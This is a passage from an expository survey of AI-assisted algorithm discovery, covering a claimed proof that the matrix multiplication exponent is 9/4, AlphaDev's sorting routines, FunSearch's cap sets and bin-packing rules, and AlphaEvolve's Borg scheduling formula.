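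Pass builds on a trick for multiplying polynomials that comes from OpenAI's proof. Suppose that A, P1, P2, P3 and P4 are polynomials in z with two coefficients each, and the goal is to multiply A by each of the other four. Three multiplications are enough, using the combinations P1 − zP2, P2 − zP3 and P3 − zP4. Multiply each by A, shift the second result by z and the third by z², and add them up. The middle terms cancel, leaving

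A·P1 − z³·A·P4

A·P1 has no terms above z² and the other part starts at z³, so the two don't overlap and one can read off both products. Subtraction then gives A·P2 and A·P3.

By itself this saves nothing, because each combination has three coefficients instead of two. With more polynomials, however, a gap of zeros opens up between the two parts of the sum, and part of one further product fits into it without making the combinations any longer. In general, c multiplications give c + 2 results, one of them partial. Repeating this in many variables compounds the gain, and Pass turns the result into a scheme like Strassen's, but for much larger blocks. For a given c, the method can reach any exponent above

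1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is about 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000, all of which beat the bounds from the laser method. For large c the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 1.5 × 1.5 = 9/4. A specialist can follow where the number comes from, which nobody could do with 2.371177. The algorithm is still useless in practice because of its constant factors, which Pass describes as "enormous".

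On November 24 OpenAI published a 111-page proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², which do not raise the exponent above 2.

The proof is by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

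OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean. Maier read the short statement that Lean checks. It defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one step, and requires every output to equal the corresponding entry of the matrix product as an exact formula. The theorem is that the exponent for such programs is 9/4 over every field. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) records an outside rebuild of the proof on December 5. Two separate checking programs accepted all of it, about 258,000 lines, with no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The written paper relies on companion papers for the theorem about networks, but the Lean version includes a proof of that theorem.

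The Lean version doesn't cover everything in the paper. Its programs can't divide, although Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. It also leaves out a bound for matrices of a fixed size, which is that multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4×4 matrices this gives a minimum of only 12, so it can't settle whether 48 is the best possible, and the bound exceeds 2.5n² only when n is above 625.

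The parts without a formal proof are less certain. OpenAI warns in its notes on the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of them "could have issues". Maier reports that in October the company withdrew three unformalised papers in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had never expected proving a lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he now assumes that such proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless there is evidence otherwise, but thinks people may need years to understand them.

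One important consequence of the theorem about lists became widely known only after publication. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that the theorem also applies to ordinary logic circuits. It shows that the number of gates needed to test whether all the words in a list are different must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought a bound of this kind since the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had noticed this consequence. OpenAI's Lean proof covered only the special networks, so Go Check Yourself wrote and checked the step from those networks to circuits.

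## AlphaDev: sorting routines in machine code, 2023

In June 2023 Google DeepMind published sorting routines that its system AlphaDev had found by reinforcement learning. A standard C++ library was already using some of them. A handful of test inputs can be enough to prove a short sorting routine correct, just as checking a finite list of equations can prove a matrix multiplication scheme correct.

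Programs that sort long lists usually split them into smaller and smaller pieces, then sort the smallest pieces with a special routine. These small routines run so often that saving one instruction can be worthwhile. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes routines for exactly three, four or five items, and variable routines that accept any number of items up to a limit.

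### One instruction at a time

The best human-designed routines for sorting a fixed number of items were sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two positions and swap their contents if they are out of order. On common Intel and AMD processors, one step takes four instructions. The first copies a value to a spare register so that it isn't lost, the second compares the two values, and the last two are conditional moves, which copy a value only if the comparison had a certain result. Three items need three steps, or 12 instructions, plus three to load the items from memory and three to store them, which makes 18. The code is branch-free, meaning that the same instructions run in the same order whatever the data.

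AlphaDev builds a routine by playing a single-player game, much as AlphaTensor did for matrix multiplication. It starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction to the end. Its neural network receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running that program on a set of test inputs. The network outputs a probability for each possible next instruction and separately predicts the correctness and speed of the finished program.

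Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev uses a tree search guided by its network to look ahead before each move, and the network learns from finished games. AlphaDev picks the next instruction according to how often the search explored it.

The reward combined correctness, judged by comparing the program's outputs with sorted lists, and speed. For branch-free routines, the speed part was a penalty for length, because length and running time were almost perfectly correlated. For routines that sort lists of varying length, up to five items, the correlation was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster, and the team rewarded measured time instead. Measuring is slow, but the network could predict running times, so the team had to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs.

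When AlphaDev optimised for length, it found routines with the following numbers of instructions:

| Items | Fixed, human | Fixed, AlphaDev | Variable, human | Variable, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 33 | 21 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 66 | 37 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 115 | 63 |

When AlphaDev optimised for measured time, its routines for inputs of variable length were 4 to 6% faster than the human ones. The human routine for up to four items checks the length and jumps to a separate sorting network for each length. AlphaDev's routine sorts the first three items and, if there is a fourth, inserts it with simplified code.

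### The swap move

A shortcut that the team named the swap move saves one instruction when sorting three items. The routine first puts the second and third items in order, giving B and C, with B at most C. Register X holds the first item, A, while Y holds B, Z holds C, and S is spare. The table shows the rest of the routine for A = 9, B = 4 and C = 7.

| Instruction | Ordinary network | AlphaDev |
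|---|---|---|
| Copy Z to S | S = 7 | S = 7 |
| Compare X with S | 9 is larger | 9 is larger |
| If X was not larger, copy X to S | S stays 7 | S stays 7 |
| If X was larger, copy X to Z | Z = 9 | Z = 9 |
| Copy S to X | X = 7 | (dropped) |
| Compare X with Y | 7 is larger | 9 is larger |
| If X was not larger, copy Y to S | S stays 7 | S stays 7 |
| If X was larger, copy Y to X | X = 4 | X = 4 |

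Both versions end with 4, 7 and 9 in X, S and Z. The dropped instruction replaces A in register X with the smaller of A and C. If A is at most C, this changes nothing. If A is greater than C, B is the smallest item, because B is at most C, and the last steps put it in X with or without the instruction. The instruction can therefore be dropped only because the first step has put B and C in order. If B were 7 and C were 4, the shorter version would give 7, 4, 9.

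### Why thirteen tests are enough

Three 32-bit numbers can take about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of values, far too many to test, but three items can be ordered in only 13 ways, including ties. Six of these have no ties. Another six have exactly two equal items, because there are three possible pairs and each pair can be larger or smaller than the remaining item. In the last, all three items are equal.

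The lists (50, 7, 7) and (2, 1, 1) have the same ordering. A routine that only copies and compares items always has a copy of some item in each register it uses. Its first comparison therefore has the same result for both lists, so it makes the same copies. Each later comparison involves items from the same original positions, so it also has the same result for both lists. If the routine turns (2, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 2), it must turn (50, 7, 7) into (7, 7, 50). So one test for each ordering covers every possible input.

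This argument holds only if the routine always finishes and its result does not depend on what the registers contained beforehand. The routine must also not do arithmetic on the items or compare them with fixed numbers, since a routine that treated items above 1,000 differently could pass all 13 tests on small numbers and still be wrong. Comparisons must follow a consistent order, which excludes the floating-point value "not a number" because it is not less than, equal to or greater than anything. The processor must also work as documented.

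The tests with ties are necessary. Suppose the last three instructions in AlphaDev's column instead compare S with Y and, if S is larger, copy Y to X and then S to Y. This routine is just as short and sorts all six strict orderings, leaving the results in X, Y and Z, but it returns 2, 1, 2 when given 2, 1, 1.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested candidates on every ordering, including ties, which requires 13 tests for three items, 75 for four and 541 for five. Eight items would require 545,835. For sorting networks, a theorem reduces the eight-item count to 256, because a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list. The theorem fails for machine code in which comparing and moving are separate instructions. The team found a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four 0s and 1s but not 4, 3, 2, 1. They proved a version of the theorem for a restricted class of programs and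 limited their search for six, seven and eight items to that class. The search shortened the programs by three, two and one instructions respectively.

### Into the C++ library

The AlphaDev team translated its routines for three, four and five items into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the LLVM compiler project's C++ standard library. *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022) limits their use to ordinary numbers with standard comparisons. The routine for three items uses the swap move once, and the routine for four is an ordinary sorting network. The routine for five uses the swap move three times and corresponds to a 43-instruction version, which gave more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one.

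The team exhaustively tested its own machine code, but a compiler generates new machine code from the C++. One reviewer, Klauser (2022), saw no way to force the compiler to use conditional moves. The argument about orderings also applies to the C++ code, because that code only compares and copies items, but the argument then depends on the compiler being correct.

The reviewers' comments were mostly about ordinary software engineering. O'Dwyer (2022) noticed that the code made unnecessary copies of the comparison function and asked for a test to catch this. Dionne (2022) called the patch a "no-brainer" once it applied only to comparisons known to benefit. Dionne also welcomed new tests checking that the output is sorted and contains the same items as the input.

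The maintainers added the code in April 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared. It was still in the LLVM source in May 2026, with a comment that the swap move assumes two of its items are already in order. A programmer changing the code can therefore see which condition to preserve.

The team measured how much less time the library took to sort 32-bit whole numbers with the new routines:

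| List length | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 61.0% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | no clear difference |

The overall speedup reported for lists of more than 250,000 items is about 1.7%. Across the three processors and three number types, results for the longest lists ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower. The slowdown was for floating-point numbers on the Intel chip.

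### Shorter and faster routines

Mankowitz and colleagues reported proving by brute-force search that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) soon gave two counterexamples, a 14-instruction program with a loop and a 15-instruction program without branches. The second program combines the results of three comparisons into a single number, then looks up in a small table where each item belongs.

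The 15-instruction program can missort inputs that include negative numbers. It reads comparison results from the processor's carry flag, which treats all numbers as non-negative, so given 1, −1 and 2, it returns 1, 2, −1. Thirteen tests on positive numbers would miss this error. The 14-instruction program doesn't have this problem, so the claim that 17 is the minimum can hold only for the kinds of instruction that the AlphaDev team searched.

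Neri also wrote a plain C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's took 6 to 29% longer to run, depending on the compiler and processor. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) credits Neri with a single routine that was both shorter and faster than AlphaDev's, but the faster routine was one instruction longer.

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, used a conventional search that tracks what a partial program does to every strict ordering at once. The search discards any program that has lost an item in one of the orderings, and merges programs that leave the same register contents. They left out loading and storing, and found that sorting three items takes at least 11 instructions. Adding three loads and three stores makes 17, the same as AlphaDev's routine. For four items, two weeks of exhaustive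 search found no program with 19 instructions, so the ordinary network's 20 is the minimum, which explains why AlphaDev found no improvement.

These minimums assume that all the items stay in registers throughout. For five items, Ullrich and Hack give an apparent minimum of about 33 instructions, but AlphaDev's 42-instruction routine has only 32 excluding its ten loads and stores. It loads some items late and stores others early, which leaves more registers free in between. The minimum for five items is therefore unsettled, and the result for four may not cover routines that load and store items this way.

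Ullrich and Hack also argue that testing a routine on the strict orderings is enough to prove it correct. The routine that turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2 is a counterexample, because it uses only the instructions they allow. Their list of 5,602 shortest routines for three items may therefore include some that fail on ties. Their minimums are unaffected, since any correct routine must also sort the strict orderings.

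The 5,602 routines all had the same length, but their times on a standard test ranged from 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds. AlphaDev's took 6.7 milliseconds and ranked 1,494th, behind a simple handwritten C++ routine. Allowing instructions that directly return the smaller or larger of two values cut the minimum length for three items to 8 instructions and the best time to about 4.6 milliseconds. So a routine proven to be the shortest for one set of instructions may not be the fastest, and another set may allow a shorter one.

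### How much of the gain came from AlphaDev

Most of the speedup probably came from an older idea, which is to write sorting routines without branches. The library's previous routines used branches, and a processor loses time when it wrongly predicts which way a branch will go, as often happens with randomly ordered items. The new routine for four items contains no discovery by AlphaDev, yet it cut the time by 57 to 70% on 32-bit integers. Removing the branches must account for that, and probably for most of the gain at three and five items too. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that branch-free code from sorting networks makes such libraries significantly faster.

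The gain on long lists was also small compared with what people achieved elsewhere in the same function. In March 2022, *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022) proposed a known method for splitting lists into smaller pieces and reported up to 50% better performance.

Simpler searches could also find equally short routines. Mankowitz and colleagues adapted STOKE's random search to sorting. When they started it from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev's lengths for three, four and five items with less computation. Ullrich and Hack's search took 0.1 seconds for three items, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five on a notebook computer. They put AlphaDev's times at 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17 hours on specialised chips. However, their fastest settings can discard some of the shortest programs, and their search relied on shortcuts specific to sorting.

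The evidence for reinforcement learning is better where such knowledge is lacking or a program's length doesn't reliably predict its speed. Starting from an empty program, the random search failed to find the best fixed routines, although it tried far more programs than AlphaDev. For variable routines, AlphaDev found faster programs than the random search did, even when the random search started from a good one. Ullrich and Hack didn't attempt variable routines.

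## FunSearch: short programs written by a language model, and whether people learn from reading them, from 2023

In December 2023 Google DeepMind described FunSearch, a system in which a large language model writes short Python functions and a search keeps the best ones. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to improve on known results in mathematics and on standard methods for packing items into bins. They also argued that people can learn more from a short program than from the list of numbers it outputs. Other researchers have since tested this argument on the packing programs, with mixed results.

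### Points with no three in a line

The best-known FunSearch result is a cap set, which is a set of grid points with no three in a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Three different points are in a line if their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and their second coordinates do too. For example, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) are in a line because both sums are 3.

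Any two points therefore determine the third point on their line. The points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form six pairs:

| Pair | Third point on the line |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

None of the third points is in the set, so the four points are a cap set. The right-hand column contains the other five points of the grid, so adding any of them would complete a line.

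The same definition works in more dimensions. In four dimensions, the grid's 81 points correspond to the cards of the game SET, and the largest cap set has 20 points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions.

### One function to evolve

In FunSearch, the LLM writes a function rather than a list of points. The function, named "priority", gives every point a number. People first write the skeleton, the fixed part of the program, which calls this function and then repeatedly adds the available point with the highest number. After each addition, the skeleton works out the third point on every new line and rules that point out. Fawzi (2026), one of the system's designers, notes in the slides *FunSearch* that this guarantees a cap set. The priority function can therefore affect only the size of the set, which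 is the score.

The search starts from a function that returns 0 for every point. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so it collects exactly the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. In eight dimensions that gives 256 points.

Each prompt shows the LLM two earlier versions of the function, with the better one second, and then the first line of a new version. The LLM, a Google code model named Codey with no extra training on these problems, writes the rest. An evaluator runs the new function inside the skeleton. It discards functions that crash or exceed a time limit (30 seconds for cap sets) and stores the others with their scores.

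FunSearch divides the stored programs among ten separate populations, called islands. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and the new one goes back there. This separation keeps one family of programs from taking over the search before the others have time to improve. Every four hours, the system empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, the system favours programs with high scores and, among those with identical scores, shorter ones.

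FunSearch uses about a million LLM samples per search. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests on a related problem with parts of the system removed. The full system solved the problem in two of five runs. Showing the LLM one earlier program instead of two reduced this to one of five, and versions with no skeleton, no evolution or only one island never solved it. Five runs are too few to rank these parts, although average scores fell most without the skeleton or without evolution. The evidence that the LLM matters is stronger, because a version that used random edits instead stopped improving well short of a solution, even after more than 50 million programs.

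### 512 points in eight dimensions

FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. In dimensions three to seven, it only matched the best known sizes.

Checking the new set works as in the two-dimensional example. For each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs of points, a computer works out the third point and confirms that it isn't in the set. As with the matrix multiplication schemes, anyone can run this check, but it doesn't show that a better result is impossible.

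Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. Peran and colleagues treat this as part of a reproducibility crisis, and argue that researchers should report all their runs, not just the best. The low success rate casts no doubt on the set itself, but at that rate, people using the method on another problem would need about 24 runs for an even chance of success, and they wouldn't know in advance whether there was anything to find.

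The researchers could partly explain the set. They noticed that the first 128 points the program added were exactly half of the 256 points that contain no zeros, and the code suggested which half. It compares the entries in three pairs of positions, and the 128 points are those in which at least two pairs match.

The other 384 points were harder to describe. The researchers' simplified program for the set lists 32 patterns of zero and non-zero positions, with further conditions on some of them. The construction resembles the Hill cap, a known one in six dimensions, but the researchers left open whether the idea extends to higher dimensions. They learned much more about what the set looks like than about why it has no lines. Their description came from studying the points as well as the code, and the order in which the original program had added the points was a useful clue.

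### A symmetry that led to a better search

The strongest case for reading the code comes from the related problem of how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions n. For large n, its size is roughly Cⁿ, where C is an unknown constant. Before FunSearch, mathematicians knew that C was between 2.2180 and 2.756.

Raising the lower limit requires a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set is such a recipe, written as a list of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that all have the same length and the same number of non-zero entries. No two strings can have their non-zero entries in exactly the same positions. Any three strings must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and a 1 or 2.

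FunSearch found a complete admissible set of strings of length 12 with seven non-zero entries, which raised the lower limit to 2.2184. The researchers then looked at the program. For each of the 12 positions, it used only the remainder after dividing the position's number by 4, and it compared only entries four or eight places apart. The positions therefore formed four groups of three, and rotating the three entries within a group left a string's priority unchanged.

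The researchers checked the finished set and found that it had the same symmetry. This wasn't guaranteed, because the skeleton also skips strings that break the rules. Fewer than 1% of complete sets of this size are symmetric, but all three successful runs produced a symmetric one.

They then guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist, and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those. For strings of length 24, this cut the number of combinations from 3²⁴, about 282 billion, to 7⁸, about 5.8 million, even before fixing the number of non-zero entries. FunSearch found a set of 237,984 strings, which raised the lower limit to 2.2202. People had read a program, described a general property without referring to the code, and used that property to find a set the original search could not have reached.

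Running FunSearch again on its own program helped the researchers see the pattern. They changed the score to penalise functions that gave high priorities to strings the skeleton then had to reject. The resulting program was longer but showed the groups more clearly.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. He didn't consider the technique especially promising or its contribution to mathematics unusually great. He had a defensible point about the mathematics, since the new limit closed only about 0.4% of the gap between the old limits. But his view of the technique has held up poorly, as researchers now use LLM-driven program search very widely, including in AlphaEvolve, which evolves much larger programs.

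### Packing bins

The other main test was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few bins as possible. The usual rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved a function that scores every available bin for each new item, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

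The researchers evolved one function for item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, and another for sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve similar to the distribution of sizes in many real scheduling problems. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum calculated with all the items known in advance.

| Test items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
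|---|---|---|---|
| 120, evenly spread | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 1,000, evenly spread | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000, Weibull | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 100,000, Weibull | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

These gains were much easier to reproduce than the cap set result. FunSearch beat both standard rules in all ten runs on Weibull items. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate implementation that used a different LLM and also beat best fit on the evenly spread items.

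### Other kinds of items

The tests in the table used items much like those in the search. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five rules evolved with LLMs, three of them from FunSearch, with five hand-designed rules on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. The problems covered many bin sizes and mixes of items.

Best fit came first overall. FunSearch's rule for evenly spread items came second, although it was never the sole winner on any collection. Its Weibull rule, which had looked almost perfect on one kind of item, came last on every collection. On average it used 113% more bins than a simple lower bound, compared with about 6% for best fit. Tuning the numbers in the evolved rules improved the Weibull rule by less than 1% and made the rule for evenly spread items 2.5% worse.

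Unsurprisingly, a rule evolved for one kind of item does badly on another, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues had claimed only that their rules carried over to larger numbers of items. But it matters to users whether they can tell from the code that a rule will fail.

### One rule that people can read and one they can't

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tried to work out what the evolved rules do. The rule for evenly spread items, which they call c12, was fairly easy. It is a list of conditions on the space that would be left in a bin. Suppose that an item of size 40 arrives and three bins have room:

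| Free space | Space left afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 2 |
| 55 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 90 | 50 | 0.99 |

The rule uses the first bin, as best fit would. Without that bin, best fit would choose the one with 55 units free, leaving a gap of 15. No item is smaller than 20, so none could fit in that gap. The evolved rule instead chooses the bin with 90 units free. It accepts a gap of 7 or less and otherwise requires one of more than 21. Five of its eleven branches can be deleted without changing any decision.

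A reader can also predict how c12 will behave elsewhere. If bins hold 10,000 units, nearly every placement leaves more than 21 units of space, and all bins where this happens get the same score. The skeleton takes the first of these bins, so the rule behaves almost exactly like first fit. This probably explains why it did respectably in the broader comparison.

The Weibull rule, c14, is shorter but much harder to understand. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free out of 100, it calculates

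(b − 100)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

It makes this number negative unless the item fits exactly. It then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list, so the order of the bins can change the decision, although nothing about the packing problem explains why it should. Suppose s = 40 and the only partly filled bins with room have 70 and 45 units free. If the bin with 70 comes first, the rule opens a new bin. If the bin with 45 comes first, the rule puts the item in the bin with 70.

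Herrmann and Pallez couldn't get further by reading the code, so they compared c14's choices, item by item, with those of a rule that always uses the emptiest open bin. They found that c14 roughly takes an exact fit if there is one, otherwise uses a partly filled bin if more than about 20 units would remain, and opens a new bin if neither is possible. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. As they point out, they would have had to do the same experiments with a program whose code they couldn't see.

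They then wrote a simple rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The rule puts an item in the fullest bin that has room for it if the gap left would be at most a. Otherwise it uses a bin where the gap would be at least b, and if there is none, it opens a new bin. With suitable numbers, the rule did 0.71% better than c12 and 0.12% better than c14 on the items for which FunSearch had evolved them. It also worked on other distributions once they had chosen new numbers, which took minutes on a laptop.

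Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the evolved rules are an empirical success and not a mathematical discovery, partly because they found no earlier work on these distributions that FunSearch could have improved on. But their own work supports part of the original argument, because they got their better rule by analysing FunSearch's. They also acknowledge that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that several of the evolved rules accept only very tight fits, but they hadn't turned this into a rule that other people could adjust.

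### Tools for following a search

A long search produces hundreds of programs, and people who want to steer it have to understand many of them while it runs. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students with experience designing algorithms. Each spent about an hour exploring a finished search of 50 programs in the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to FunSearch.

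They could read the code but had trouble seeing the idea behind each program. One said that there was "lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". Two said the most helpful part was the LLM's short notes on the purpose of each change, although the interface made these easy to miss. One of the paper's co-authors, an experienced user, routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

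The researchers then built EvoMaestro, an interface that shows the whole search as a tree, summarises the strategies tried so far and has an LLM explain selected code. Users can suggest a change, merge two programs or exclude one from further use. Twelve people tried both EvoMaestro and the ShinkaEvolve interface for 25 minutes each, with the order and tasks balanced. They had to pick promising programs, describe their strategies, look for weaknesses in the evaluator and propose changes.

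On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well they could understand the search at 6.20 on average with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with the other interface. Their median rating of mental workload was 3.08 with EvoMaestro, down from 4.25 with the other interface. These differences are consistent enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain because only twelve people took part.

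These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, not whether they were right. The LLM's explanations of code received the highest rating of any feature, but a fluent, mistaken explanation could also have raised the ratings. Participants could easily tell which interface was new, and three of them had taken part in the earlier interviews. A stronger test would score people's predictions of what a program does on a new input. The study also didn't compare the quality of the programs people ended up with.

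A longer trial shows how inspection can help. The co-author used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days to work on routing traffic in a computing cluster. He noticed that the best programs ran for at most 20 seconds although the limit was 50, and told the system to keep searching until just before the limit. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500, and after further changes it reached 45,800. Nobody ran the same search without him, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement was due to his guidance.

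### Evolved programs in quantum chemistry

In 2026 researchers used the Hive, another platform that uses an LLM to evolve programs, to develop programs for finding a molecule's ground state (its state of lowest energy) with a quantum computer. For lithium hydride, water and fluorine, the evolved programs needed significantly fewer quantum resources than the leading methods for near-term machines. By studying the programs, the researchers identified the functions responsible for this reduction. They also ran the resulting circuits on a Quantinuum quantum computer to estimate how good the hardware must be to reach chemically useful precision.

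Other chemists who know which functions save resources can decide what to keep and what to try in their own programs, which they couldn't do from a score alone. The results cover only three small molecules, so showing that the same functions help with larger ones would take new tests or an explanation of why the functions work.

### When code explains a result

Short code isn't necessarily easy to understand. The Weibull packing rule needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but two specialists couldn't understand it, while c12 has more than twenty lines and is easy to follow. The program for admissible sets became clearer when it became longer. FunSearch's bias towards short programs may favour regular solutions, but a person still has to find the regularity.

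Source code explained a result when people could restate what it did as a general rule and use that rule to predict something new. People used the symmetry to predict that larger symmetric sets might exist, and a search found them. The gap rule in c12 lets people predict which gaps to avoid when the smallest item is a different size. The code of c14 reproduces every packing decision exactly, but people could not get such a rule from it until they had studied its behaviour from outside.

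People can trust the 512-point cap set without an explanation because they can check it. No check covers how a packing rule will perform on items that haven't arrived yet, so anyone who can't explain the rule has to test it again whenever the mix of items changes.

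## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs, from 2025

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that edits whole files of code instead of one short function. Google has used it on its data centres, chips and AI model training, and any Google Cloud customer has been able to use it since July 2026. Anyone can check the mathematical objects it has found, but almost all the evidence for its industrial results comes from Google and its customers.

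### One candidate, step by step

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list how the system differs from FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| LLM samples per search | Millions | Thousands |
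| LLMs | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Leading models, with better results from better ones |
| Scores | One | Several |

The user writes the evaluator and marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the code stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton. In the paper's example, the program trains an image classifier. The marked parts define the network and its settings, and the evaluator measures accuracy.

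AlphaEvolve first picks a program to improve from its database, along with others as inspiration. In the illustration, the program to improve has an accuracy of 86.2%, and the prompt includes an earlier one that reached 79.6%. Users can add equations, research papers or their own advice to the prompt. An LLM can also suggest instructions to include, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions separately.

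An LLM then proposes edits, each of which quotes a passage of the current code exactly and gives its replacement. In the illustration, one edit increases the number of blocks of layers in the network from three to six, and another replaces the learning rule Adam with AdamW. Novikov and colleagues used two LLMs. Gemini 2.0 Flash was faster and produced more candidates, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ideas.

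AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program. To save time, users can arrange the tests in stages, so that a candidate reaches the slow ones only if it does well on the quick ones. They can also have an LLM grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

Finally, the new program goes into the database with its scores. As in FunSearch, the database is divided into separate islands. It also borrows from MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each kind, so a good short program can stay alongside a better long one. Novikov and colleagues report that optimizing for several scores often improved even the one they cared about most. They suggest that programs that do well in different ways give the LLM more varied examples.

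They tested the importance of these parts by removing them one at a time. On the search for matrix multiplication schemes, results got worse when they

- showed the LLM only the original program every time, so that nothing evolved
- left background information out of the prompt
- stopped evolving the prompt's instructions
- let AlphaEvolve change only one function
- used only a small LLM.

They tried only the first two changes on a second problem, about packing spheres, and both made the results worse. Each result is an average over three runs. This is reasonable evidence that the parts help on mathematical problems with quick, exact scores, but the tests didn't cover any of Google's engineering problems.

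### A scheduling rule in seven lines

Google's data centres run on a system called Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule is

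score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, although it also considers other objectives. Suppose that a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 8 | 128 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 40 | 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The last two terms of the formula add up to 2 if c and m are equal, and to more if they differ. The rule therefore avoids machine B, where the job would leave 4 cores alongside 112 GB of memory, much of which might then be stranded. The first two terms favour machines with more free space, which is why C ranks above A. Unlike with FunSearch's Weibull packing rule, a reader can see the purpose of each term. A reader can also see that the published code would divide by zero if a job requested no memory, but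 can't tell from the formula why the four terms should count equally.

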